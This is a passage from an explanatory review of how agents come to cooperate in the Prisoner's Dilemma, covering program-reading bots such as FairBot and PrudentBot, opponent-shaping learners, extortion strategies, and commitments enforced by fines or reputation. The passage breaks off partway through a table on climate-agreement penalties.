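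The second requirement stands in for Danielson's condition that cooperation be necessary. PrudentBot can't observe what its opponent would do if PrudentBot defected, so it examines how the opponent treats a known defector. Barasz and colleagues prove that, within their framework, a program has to consult some third party like this. If FairBot cooperates with a program, then FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with it, so the program can't distinguish them by considering only how they treat it. The forum post *yet more modal combat* proposes a design that uses two proof systems of different strength instead of a third party, but it claims cooperation with only some FairBots.

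PrudentBot also needs stronger axioms for its second proof. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Showing this requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds consistency as an axiom. Without it, PrudentBot wouldn't cooperate with copies of itself.

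| Agent | Copy of itself | Unconditional cooperator | Always-defect opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **CliqueBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Oesterheld's simulator** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
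| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Trained DCL agent** | Cooperates | Cooperates if the partner commits, otherwise defects | Defects |

A constrained maximizer is a conditional cooperator if all that matters is whether it expects its partner to cooperate. CliqueBot and PrudentBot have the same entries, but CliqueBot defects against almost everyone. Oesterheld showed that FairBot, PrudentBot and his simulator all cooperate with one another, as long as PrudentBot tolerates the simulator's occasional cooperation with DefectBot.

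### Is it right to defect on CooperateBot?

The simplest argument for exploitation is that it pays: defecting on CooperateBot earns 0 instead of −1. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, thought that rationality should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". (Binmore also considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.)

Barasz and colleagues add that people are too easily tempted to think of these programs as people. They argue that many real situations resemble a game against CooperateBot, and that people would defect in them without hesitation. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated into something that put you in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates.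 Staying at home is defection, but nobody would feel obliged to go out and spread the virus in return for its cooperation.

The virus example works because nobody cares about a virus's interests. PrudentBot gains 1 point by exploiting CooperateBot, which loses 2, so an agent that valued its partner's points at more than half its own would prefer to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues say in a footnote that enough concern for the virus would change the payoffs, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting on CooperateBot is therefore the best reply by definition if the payoffs already include everything the agent cares about. But the DCL agents' rewards leave out the partner's welfare, so a calculation based on them can't show that exploitation is acceptable.

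Exploiting unconditional cooperators also keeps them from becoming numerous enough to support defectors. In a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, both types earn −1, so CooperateBots can spread by chance. Once they make up more than half the population, a newly arrived DefectBot averages more than −1 and can spread at their expense. PrudentBots prevent this by exploiting CooperateBots. If a share u of the population is CooperateBots and the rest are PrudentBots, the CooperateBots average −3 + 2u and the PrudentBots average −1 + u, which is always higher.

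A reader disputed that protection in a comment on the forum post where LaVictoire, a co-author, announced the paper. Without CooperateBots, PrudentBots and FairBots earn the same, so a population of PrudentBots can drift into FairBots and then into CooperateBots. The reader concluded that such populations end in mutual defection. That seems too strong for the three simple types, because any surviving FairBots earn −1 from each other while DefectBots earn −2. The outcome depends on how many FairBots are left and how often new types appear.

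Self-interest can also count against exploitation. A program that cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with CooperateBot would cooperate with FairBot and defect against PrudentBot. If such programs make up a share v of the population and CooperateBots a share u, PrudentBot gains u from exploitation and loses v from these defections, so it does worse than FairBot when v is larger than u. Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best against every opponent, because some opponent can always punish whatever feature of its code made it successful. They doubt that the stranger examples would arise naturally. A partner that cares how others treat the defenceless is easier to imagine, at least among people.

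A program that checks whether its partner can be exploited may also defect against a partner it would do better to cooperate with. Suppose PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot at least 99% of the time, and it meets Oesterheld's simulator with ε at 0.05. The simulator defects against DefectBot only 95% of the time, so PrudentBot defects. It averages −1.9, whereas cooperating would have earned it −1.

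### Learning to respond to the partner's policy

FairBot and PrudentBot are hand-written programs, and their idea is hard to apply to trained agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why one neural network can't simply read another. A large network has millions of parameters, and a network that reads it would have to be even larger. Rearranging a network's hidden units also changes the order of its parameters but not its behaviour, which is the same problem CliqueBot has with comments.

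Their alternative is to write policies as ordinary source code. A language model reads the partner's program, writes a program that does well against it, and revises it using error messages and game results. The two players take turns. Lin and colleagues, who include three of the four people behind DCL, tested this on three coordination games and a food-gathering task. The players quickly found the best joint outcome in the coordination games, but their performance in the food-gathering task was unstable and fell in later steps.

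They didn't test this on the Prisoner's Dilemma, although they prove that two FairBots are in equilibrium there. Their printed programs for one coordination game suggest that exploitation could be a difficulty. The language model read the partner's program before writing its own, but each program it wrote always plays the same action, whatever the partner's code contains. That works in a coordination game, where the best reply to a fixed action is to match it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a program that always cooperates is to always defect.

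Starting from FairBot might not help. CooperateBot and FairBot both earn −1 against FairBot, and CooperateBot is much easier to write. If the language model chose CooperateBot, the other player's next reply would be DefectBot, and mutual defection would follow. The method returns whichever pair of programs had the highest joint payoff along the way. That could be FairBot and CooperateBot, which cooperate but aren't in equilibrium, because the player with FairBot would gain by switching to DefectBot.

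Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, keep the learning by gradient and reduce each policy to a single number. Player i chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5, and its probability of cooperating also depends on the partner's number θⱼ:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ + γθⱼ)))

The coupling γ sets how strongly each player responds to the other's number. At γ = 0 the players ignore each other, and selfish learning leads to defection. With the payoffs used here, a player that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. If two players are equally cooperative and one raises its number slightly, its own cooperation rises by a small amount δ and its partner's by γδ. The payoff of the player that raised its number changes by −δ + 2γδ, which is positive if γ is above one half.

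Todorov and colleagues derive the general threshold for players who start near 50% cooperation. With R for mutual cooperation, T for defecting on a cooperator, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, it is:

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the predicted switch from defection to cooperation is at γ = 3/7. When players were trained at 100 values of γ, with 20 random starting points for each, the switch occurred close to that value.

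Agents that learn to cooperate can still be exploited. At γ = 0.7, above the threshold, Todorov and colleagues found that a player facing a partner at the cooperative extreme could gain about 1 point by lowering its own number. If the partner stays at 5 and the player moves to −4.7, the player cooperates 23% of the time and the partner still cooperates 85% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the player gets about −0.54 and the partner about −2.38, which is less than the partner could have guaranteed itself by defecting. At γ = 1.5, the partner responds strongly enough to make the cooperative extreme an equilibrium.

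Suppose the model is extended to a partner whose number is 5 and who cooperates whatever the player does. Cooperating then only lowers the player's own payoff, so learning pushes its number down to −5. But its coupling, γ, still makes it respond to the partner's 5, so it cooperates 18% of the time if γ is 0.7 and 92% of the time if γ is 1.5. Unlike PrudentBot, the strongly coupled player can't fully exploit an unconditional cooperator, even when doing so would increase its payoff.

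In these experiments, Todorov and colleagues chose the coupling themselves. They also replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network and let players learn the coupling. Players that started with a coupling ratio of 1.5 reached high joint payoffs, but those that started with no sensitivity to either number didn't reliably learn to cooperate, even though the network could represent a cooperative policy.

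## Can the same behaviour be learned in repeated play without enforcement?

Programs that read each other's code can respond to a partner before anyone has acted, while players who meet repeatedly can respond only to what the partner has already done. If a player expects its partner to answer a defection by defecting later, cooperating can be in its own interest even though nothing forces either of them to cooperate.

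The best-known strategies of this kind are grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's previous action.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose a player's partner uses grim trigger. If the player always cooperates, it gets −1 in every round, which is worth −1/(1 − γ) with a discount factor of γ. If it defects, it gets 0 once and then −2 in every later round, which is worth −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

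−1 ≥ −2γ, or γ ≥ 1/2

The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. A player who values all rounds equally then needs at least an even chance of meeting its partner again.

Tit-for-tat has the same threshold, for a simpler reason. A player who cooperates loses 1 point, but a tit-for-tat partner then cooperates in the next round, which adds 2 points, worth 2γ after discounting. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if 2γ is at least 1.

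Grim trigger's threat is credible because once both players expect defection, neither gains by cooperating. Tit-for-tat's threat is less credible. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, retaliation makes them alternate endlessly between (D, C) and (C, D), which averages −1.5 each. Ignoring the defection would return both players to −1, so the injured player does better not to retaliate if γ is above one half. A mistaken defection sets off the same alternation between tit-for-tat players, and it permanently ends cooperation between grim trigger players.

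The threat also works only if the players do not know which round is last. If both know that the tenth round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known end, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is in the Markov commitment game.

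### The cost of the first cooperative move

In repeated play, one player has to cooperate first without knowing how its partner will act, whereas in the Markov commitment game a player sees its partner's proposal before it risks anything.

Over ten undiscounted rounds against a constant defector, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each get −3 in the first round and −2 in each of the other nine, for a total of −21. An agent that cooperates only if a plan binds both players gets −20. The defector gets −18 against tit-for-tat or grim trigger and −20 against the agent that requires a binding plan.

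A player can't avoid this loss by waiting. If it defects in the first round and tries cooperation in the second, it loses the same point one round later, and if each player waits for the other to cooperate first, they never cooperate.

Tit-for-tat is often worth the one-point loss against a constant defector. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players get −10 each, while a constant defector gets −18 against tit-for-tat. Suppose a share s of partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Compared with constant defection, tit-for-tat gains 8 points with each tit-for-tat partner and loses 1 with each defector, so it does better if s is above one ninth. Players who can bind themselves don't have to risk this loss.

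### Why independent learners defect

Reciprocal strategies are easy to write down, but learners rarely find them unaided. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a 1996 experiment by Sandholm and Crites, in which two agents using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, ended up in mutual defection despite playing the game repeatedly. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), which also uses payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, reports the same outcome for independent policy-gradient learners. Rescaling the rewards to a standard range doesn't help, because it doesn't change the incentives.

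A short calculation shows why. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the agent has cooperated, and with probability b after the agent has defected. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point now and raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by a − b. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 points, so the agent gains by cooperating only if

2γ(a − b) > 1

Tit-for-tat has a gap, a − b, of 1. Constant defectors and unconditional cooperators both have a gap of 0, so the best reply to either is to defect. A network at the start of training hardly reacts to the previous round, so its gap is also close to 0. Both learners therefore move towards defection. As they do, a and b fall towards 0, and neither learner encounters the reciprocity that would make cooperation worthwhile.

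Each learner also treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that this is wrong when the partner is still learning. The error matters here because each learner ignores how its own behaviour changes what its partner learns to do.

Mutual defection isn't inevitable, though. Duque and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Q-learners that began with optimistic estimates and trained against themselves learned a strategy called Pavlov. Pavlov repeats its last action after a payoff of 0 or −1 and switches after −2 or −3. Two Pavlov players can keep cooperating, but Pavlov switches every round against a constant defector. Over ten rounds it gets −25, four points worse than tit-for-tat.

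Altmann and colleagues get around the problem by changing the rewards. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its partner. The partner replies with its own recent average minus that reward, and both agents adjust their rewards by this difference. If one agent keeps defecting on a cooperator, the difference is −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's reward changes from 0 to −3 and the cooperator's from −3 to 0. This makes cooperation the better action whatever the partner does, so an agent trained on these rewards has no incentive to learn to defect against a defector. An opponent that takes no part in the exchange keeps its reward of 0 for defecting.

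### Extortion

An unfair partner can still make cooperation the more rewarding choice if the gap between a and b is large enough. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that use this to take an unequal share. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula. With the payoffs used here, one of these strategies cooperates 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected.

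If the partner cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the extorter cooperates in a share 0.8y. Over many undiscounted rounds, the averages are as follows:

| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's average, −2 + 0.6y | Extorter's average, −2 + 1.2y |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | −2 | −2 |
| **Half the time** | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| **Always** | −1.4 | −0.8 |

The extorter's gain over the mutual defection payoff is twice the partner's, whatever the partner does. The general formula allows other ratios, and a ratio of one can give tit-for-tat.

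A learner that only maximizes its own payoff will move from the top of this table to the bottom. Each extra act of cooperation earns it a net 0.6 points, so it ends up cooperating in every round and getting −1.4, while the extorter gets −0.8. As with an unequal multi-step plan, the learner accepts because −1.4 is better than −2.

Tit-for-tat doesn't submit to extortion. Sooner or later the extorter defects after a cooperative move, tit-for-tat copies the defection, and the extorter never cooperates again. Both players end up with −2 per round. This prevents the unequal split, but tit-for-tat gets 0.6 points less per round than a player who submits.

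Two extorters who play each other also end up defecting. But each gains 0.6 from every extra act of cooperation, because its partner's gap is 0.8. If they are still learning, both therefore become more cooperative, and several of the methods below depend on this effect.

### Allowing for the partner's next lesson

In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich built reciprocity into an agent by hand. They trained one policy to cooperate and another to defect, and wrote a rule that switched the agent to the defecting policy for a while if its partner was gaining at the agent's expense.

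Jakob Foerster and colleagues showed in 2018 that agents could learn reciprocity themselves. Their method is called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the partner's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA agent instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the update that a self-interested partner would make next. That update depends on θ₁. If the agent starts to reward cooperation and punish defection, its own gap widens, and the partner's next update moves the partner towards cooperation. This is worth 2 points to the agent each time it leads the partner to cooperate. The ordinary gradient misses the benefit because it holds the partner fixed. DCL also passes a gradient through the partner, but through its vote in the current game, not through its next update.

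LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters and assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Duque and colleagues describe successors that addressed such problems. Some made the updates more stable or allowed for a partner that is shaping the agent in return. Others model how the partner's choices follow from the returns it expects, instead of simulating the partner's update. Researchers call the whole family opponent shaping.

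To examine why LOLA leads to cooperation, Meulemans and colleagues later varied how many updates ahead LOLA agents looked. Agents that looked only a few updates ahead learned to cooperate, while those that looked 20 ahead got low payoffs. When a new ordinary learner trained against one of these far-sighted policies, the policy extorted it. So the low payoffs came from two agents trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection.

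Their explanation is that an agent needs experience with two kinds of partner. It learns that conditional cooperation is worthwhile from a partner that yields, and learns to stop demanding an unequal share from one that doesn't. With a short look-ahead, the imagined partner changes so little that it still behaves like another extorter, so LOLA provides both kinds of experience at once. A long look-ahead provides experience only with the yielding partner.

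### Training with mixed partners

Meulemans and colleagues then supplied both kinds of partner directly. Their learning-aware agents played 20 consecutive ten-round games with the same partner and remembered all 20 games. Some partners were naive learners, which remembered only the current game and updated their policies between games. A learning-aware agent could therefore observe how its actions changed a naive learner's behaviour. It didn't need the partner's parameters and wasn't told which kind of partner it had.

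The agents spent three-quarters of their training with naive learners and the rest with each other. They learned to extort the naive learners and to cooperate with each other. Agents trained only with naive learners defected little at the start of a run of games against one, then exploited its cooperation towards the end. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from the mixed group, the remaining agents failed to cooperate.

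The training rule also mattered. M-FOS, an earlier method, ended in defection even with the mixed partners. A naive learner averaged over 16 parallel games before each update, so any single action had little effect on what it learned. According to Meulemans and colleagues, M-FOS overweights the current game relative to these later effects by a factor equal to the number of parallel games. Their own rule, COALA-PG, corrects this.

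They also studied a simpler version of the game in which a computer can calculate the gradients exactly. Mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium when the group included naive learners, because a constant defector could gain by starting to reward a naive learner's cooperation. Tit-for-tat wasn't an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy could get naive learners to cooperate faster. Agents that started from tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with each other.

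*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) dropped the naive learners. Its agents played 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the play what kind of partner they had.

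Most random strategies reward cooperation too little. If a partner's reply depended only on the agent's last action, with a and b drawn at random, the gap between a and b would exceed one half in only one case in eight. An agent therefore does best by adapting to each partner during the game. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network's parameters stay fixed while its behaviour changes with what it has seen. Within a single game, such an agent behaves much like a naive learner, which makes it open to extortion.

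Weis and colleagues checked this chain of effects one link at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to find the best reply to its partner within a game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They let two such extorters train against each other. Both became more cooperative, within games and over the course of training.

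They ran this sequence with two algorithms. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict upcoming actions and payoffs, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours the action with the higher predicted return. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that does not simulate ahead. The A2C extorter averaged about −0.75 per round in the payoffs used here, compared with about −1.1 for the PPI extorter. A player can average −0.75 only if its partner averages −1.5 or less, so the frozen A2C agent did clearly worse than it would have under mutual cooperation. In the last step, some pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation and then fell back into mutual defection.

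With the full mixture of partners, both algorithms reached cooperation between learning agents, on average over ten runs. Agents that trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection, as did agents that received a description of their partner at the start of each game. By contrast, more information makes cooperation possible between programs that read each other's code. The description probably led to defection because it gave the full strategy of a fixed partner but identified a learning partner only as a learner. An agent could then play one way against fixed strategies and another way against learners, and its play against learners developed as it would have if learners had only met each other.

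### Aligning advantages

Duque and colleagues obtain reciprocity from a small change to an ordinary learning rule. An action's advantage is the amount by which it does better than the agent's average in that situation. A policy gradient makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βγ · (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) · A₂

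where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has done well so far, the extra term favours actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, the term favours actions that hurt the partner.

Suppose both players have been choosing at random, so that cooperating is 0.5 worse than average for the agent and 1 better than average for the partner. With β at 0.3 and γ at 0.9, and ignoring later rounds, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 0.27S, where S is the sum of past advantages. The rule favours cooperation once S is above about 1.85. If S is negative, defection becomes even more attractive.

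The agents trained in 16-round games against themselves and stored earlier versions of themselves. Across ten runs, they learned a policy that resembles tit-for-tat. The method needs an estimate of the partner's advantage, so an agent has to see its partner's rewards during training, as in decentralized DCL. It also can't get agents out of constant mutual defection, because that is a Nash equilibrium, and Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium.

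The weight β affects how well the agents resist exploitation. In a seven-player game about harvesting apples without destroying the bushes, a β of 2 led most runs to the policy with the highest joint return, but greedy players could exploit that policy. A β of 1 produced agents that guarded their own bushes and did best when greedy players were present. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train the language models described earlier because they wanted models that cooperate and are hard to exploit.

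### Which opponents did the agents face?

| Method | Training partners | With its own kind | Against constant defection | With constant cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COALA-PG, Meulemans and colleagues** | Naive learners and each other | Cooperates | Not reported in the main experiments | Not reported in the main experiments |
| **Mixed training, Weis and colleagues** | Random fixed strategies and another learner | Cooperates | No separate score stated | No separate score stated |
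| **Advantage Alignment, Duque and colleagues** | Current and earlier versions of itself | Plays much like tit-for-tat | Not exploited in two other games | Cooperates in one other game |

The tests against constant strategies come from games related to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, two agents, each with its own colour, move around a small grid and collect coins. An agent gains a point for any coin it takes but loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator, and they resisted exploitation by constant defectors. They did the same with each other and with constant defectors in a game about dividing items. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards also cooperated with each other, but they kept cooperating after their partners defected.

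None of this gives a score to compare with tit-for-tat's −21. That is the best possible score over ten rounds against a constant defector for any strategy that opens with cooperation. Each further round of cooperation lowers the score by one point, so an agent that needs several rounds to recognise its opponent will do worse.

The methods should also differ in how they treat an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat always cooperates with one and gets −1 per round. The agents of Weis and colleagues learn to find the best reply, which here is to defect. Early in the mixed training, they already defected heavily once they recognised that a partner's strategy didn't resemble tit-for-tat. They should therefore exploit an unconditional cooperator and get close to 0 per round, whereas a trained DCL agent exploits one only if the cooperator refuses to commit.

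Extortion is a harder test than constant defection, because an extorter offers its partner something better than −2. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had played only against fixed strategies, and a new opponent learned to extort it. They don't report the same attack on agents from the full mixture, which had learned to cooperate with other learners. Those agents still adapt to their partners within a game, so a new opponent might also draw them into an unequal split.

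## What happens when a commitment can be broken?

In the Markov commitment game, the environment carries out any plan that both players approve. In other settings, a player who has agreed to cooperate can usually still defect, and a commitment device can only penalize defection. Zhu and colleagues mention penalties for noncompliance as an alternative to binding players' actions, but their agents never have to choose whether to keep an agreement.

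### How large does the fine have to be?

Suppose both players have agreed to (C, C), and a player who then defects pays a fine F. The player's payoffs are as follows:

| | Partner keeps the agreement | Partner breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Player keeps the agreement** | −1 | −3 |
| **Player breaks it** | 0 − F | −2 − F |

Without a fine, breaking the agreement gains the player 1 point whatever the partner does. A fine F therefore has to be above 1 point to deter a breach. If a breach is detected with probability r, the expected fine, rF, has to be above 1. For example, if one breach in four is detected, the fine has to be above 4 points.

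Working back to the votes shows what a weak fine does to the agents' behaviour:

| Joint proposal (own action, partner's action) | Best vote if rF is above 1 | Best vote if rF is between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **(C, C)** | Yes | No |
| **(D, C)** | Yes | Either |
| **(C, D)** | No | No |
| **(D, D)** | Either | Either |

Above the threshold, self-interested players keep every agreement, so they vote as they would under perfect enforcement. Below it, they break any promise to cooperate. If two players agreed to (C, C) and were certain to be fined 0.5 for breaking the agreement, both would still defect and get −2.5, which is worse than if they had not agreed. Under weak enforcement, players still refuse exploitation and still defect without a plan, but they no longer accept mutual cooperation.

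A fine above the threshold doesn't restore the guarantee of −2 that perfect enforcement gave. A malicious or mistaken partner can break the agreement, pay the fine and leave the player with −3. If the partner breaks agreements with probability z, a player who accepts (C, C) and keeps to it averages −1 − 2z, so it should accept only if z is below one half.

If the fine goes to the victim, the victim averages −3 + rF when its partner cheats, which is better than −2 whenever rF is above 1. A fine large enough to deter a self-interested cheat therefore also protects the victim on average, although a victim whose partner escapes detection still gets −3.

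### Cheats among imitators

These thresholds assume that players calculate. Evolutionary models ask instead which strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing well. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, put four strategies into a population of 100 that plays the one-round game:

- Proposers ask their partner to commit to cooperating and pay a cost k to arrange the deal. They cooperate if the partner accepts and refuse to play if it doesn't.
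- Unconditional cooperators accept any deal and always cooperate.
- Defectors reject every deal and always defect.
- Cheats accept every deal and then defect.

A cheat has to pay its victim F. In the original payoffs, refusing to play gives both players the same as mutual defection, which is −2 here. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the model gives this table for the player choosing the row:

| | Proposer | Unconditional cooperator | Defector | Cheat |
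|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | −1 − k/2 | −1 − k | −2 − k | −3 + F − k |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| **Defector** | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **Cheat** | −F | 0 | −2 | −2 |

When two proposers meet, only one of them pays k, so each pays half on average.

Han and colleagues tested whether a single proposer would take over a population of another type more often than by chance. In a large population with these payoffs, it does so against defectors if k is below 0.4, and against cheats if F is above 1 + 5k/6. The second threshold is slightly higher than the threshold of 1 for calculating players because proposers have to recover the cost of their deals.

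With k at 0.05 and F at 4, the population consisted entirely of proposers 77% of the time, defectors 19%, cheats 2% and unconditional cooperators 2%. The compensation in this example is generous, since a proposer that meets a cheat ends up with 0.95, compared with about −1 from an honest partner. These percentages assume that new strategies appear very rarely, but in simulations proposers also dominated when players switched strategy at random up to 10% of the time.

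Proposers don't last permanently, because arranging deals lowers their payoff and unconditional cooperators do slightly better by leaving it to others. These cooperators can replace the proposers by chance, and defectors and cheats then exploit them until proposers return. The model therefore has the same weakness as the populations of FairBots and CooperateBots, where harmless cooperators make it possible for defectors to spread.

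### Who pays for the agreement?

The 2012 model leaves out a player who accepts and keeps agreements but otherwise defects. A DCL agent would behave this way if it never made the first proposal. Han, Pereira and colleagues added this strategy in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013) and called it a commitment free-rider, because it benefits from the agreement without giving up any payoff to arrange it.

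Proposers are more likely to replace these free-riders than to be replaced by them only if the arrangement cost, k, is below two-thirds of the gain from mutual cooperation, or about 0.67 here. Above that limit, free-riders replace the proposers, and cooperation disappears because free-riders defect against each other. The earlier limit of 0.4 comes from a stricter test, against defectors.

Proposers can solve this by refusing to play with anyone who won't share the cost. That raises the limit on k to 2, where two proposers who split the cost gain nothing from cooperating. It also lowers the compensation they need to resist cheats.

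Free-riders can help proposers isolate defectors in the one-round game. According to *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, proposers need this help if they can't tell in advance who will accept a deal, but succeed alone if they can.

Han and colleagues also considered cheats who sometimes avoid compensating their victims. If victims receive compensation only with probability r, rF replaces F in the conditions. With k at 0.05 and F at 4, proposers can therefore resist cheats if they collect compensation after at least about 26% of breaches.

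Agreements compare favourably with a rival model in which players could punish defectors, at a cost to themselves, without any prior deal. For an equally small cost, the punishment had to be about 14 to match the cooperation that agreements produced with much lower compensation. Punishment was more effective when costs were high, because it also hit free-riders. But punishers can target players who never agreed to anything, including cooperators, whereas in the commitment model only a player who has accepted a deal can owe compensation.

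### Reputation in place of fines

*Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) uses reputation instead of a fine, which somebody would have to collect. Before each game, both players say whether they are willing to commit, and an agreement exists only if both are. Everyone else observes the game and thinks well of players who cooperate under an agreement and badly of those who defect under one. If there is no agreement, observers don't judge either player.

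The last rule lets players refuse a partner they distrust without damaging their reputation. If refusing counted against them, a known cheat could offer to commit and force them to choose between a worse reputation and likely exploitation. Players in the Markov commitment game can likewise vote against (C, D) without penalty.

The most successful strategy committed only with partners of good reputation, cooperated under an agreement and defected otherwise. This is the accept-and-reject pattern, except that the decision to accept also depends on the partner's reputation, not only on its proposal. A DCL agent could learn this strategy only if the state included the partner's record.

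Reputation can deter cheating as a fine would, because a player that breaks an agreement loses later ones. With the payoffs used here, if each player gives up k points to arrange an agreement, mutual cooperation gives each of them 1 − k points more than failing to agree. Cheating gains a player 1 point immediately, so losing n later agreements deters it if n(1 − k) is greater than 1. When k is 0.5, the player must lose at least three agreements.

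Krellner and Han simulated nine strategies in a population of 100, starting with nobody willing to commit or cooperate. In their standard setting, observers mistook cooperation for defection, or the reverse, 1% of the time. Players cooperated more than 70% of the time in almost every case where cooperation was worth more than the agreement cost, which means k below 1 for the payoffs used here. Cooperation fell when observers made more mistakes, when players were less inclined to copy successful strategies, or when new strategies appeared less often.

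A small share of cheats survived. The most successful ones also checked reputations, so they lost no payoff on agreements with other cheats and deceived only honest partners. Cheats persisted because observers' mistakes occasionally led the careful strategy to turn down an honest partner. Players who trusted everyone therefore did slightly better and spread, and the cheats then exploited them.

This happened more often when cooperation was very valuable, because players then lost more by turning down an honest partner. Overall cooperation fell as a result. Krellner and Han suggest that people might therefore benefit from deliberately expensive commitments, such as an extravagant wedding, though they didn't let players choose how much to spend.

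The model makes reputation more effective by assuming that every player observes every game and knows for certain whether an agreement existed. Krellner and Han expect errors about the agreements themselves to make cooperation harder. Players who lose everyone's trust also have no way to earn it back if nobody will commit with them.

### Agreeing and then leaving

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let a player who has agreed to cooperate walk away instead of defecting. Players decide whether to leave after learning whether an agreement exists. If either leaves, both get the same exit payoff, which lies between −2 and −1 on the scale used here. An agreement lowers each player's payoff by k.

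The option to leave made players somewhat more willing to commit, but it didn't make them cooperate. Once agreements cost anything, cooperation fell almost to zero and most players left. Nothing enforced the agreement, so a player still did better by defecting on a cooperator. A player who expected defection did better by leaving, because the exit payoff was above −2.

Song and Han then had an institution pay a reward to players who kept their commitments. Under the strict rule, only players who cooperated received it. With an exit payoff of −1.9, cooperation became the dominant behaviour once the reward was above about 0.75, and the share of players who accepted agreements and always defected fell sharply. A reward of 0.75 wouldn't stop a calculating player, who would still gain 0.25 by defecting. But players in this model copy one another imperfectly, so cooperation can become the most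 common behaviour even when the reward is too small to make defecting unprofitable.

Under the flexible rule, players who left after agreeing also received the reward, so some committed and left at once to collect it. The strict rule prevented this and produced more cooperation. The flexible rule could still leave the population better off when the exit payoff was high and the reward was 0.5 or less, because leaving was then a good outcome in itself. Under both rules, a high agreement cost could cancel all the gains from cooperation, even when most players cooperated.

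### When fines put agents off agreeing

The evolutionary models fix each strategy in advance and let it spread or die out. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) trained agents to decide which commitments to make and keep. Four identical agents represented countries over 70 simulated years. Each year they proposed agreements, accepted or rejected them, and then chose how much to spend on cutting emissions. An agreement set a level of effort to cut methane, and an agent that fell short of its most demanding commitment received a fixed penalty.

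The game has the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma. When all four agents made equal effort under medium climate damage, each got a reward of −21.78. If one reduced its effort, its reward rose to −21.69 and the others' fell to −21.87.

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues label the penalties low, medium and high without giving their sizes. The ranges below cover three training runs with medium climate damage, and the rewards do not include the penalties.

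| Penalty | Total reward of the four agents | Broken commitments | Average accepted effort (0 to 1) | Peak warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | −89.50 to −88.15 | Not applicable | Not reported | 1.539 to 1.560 |
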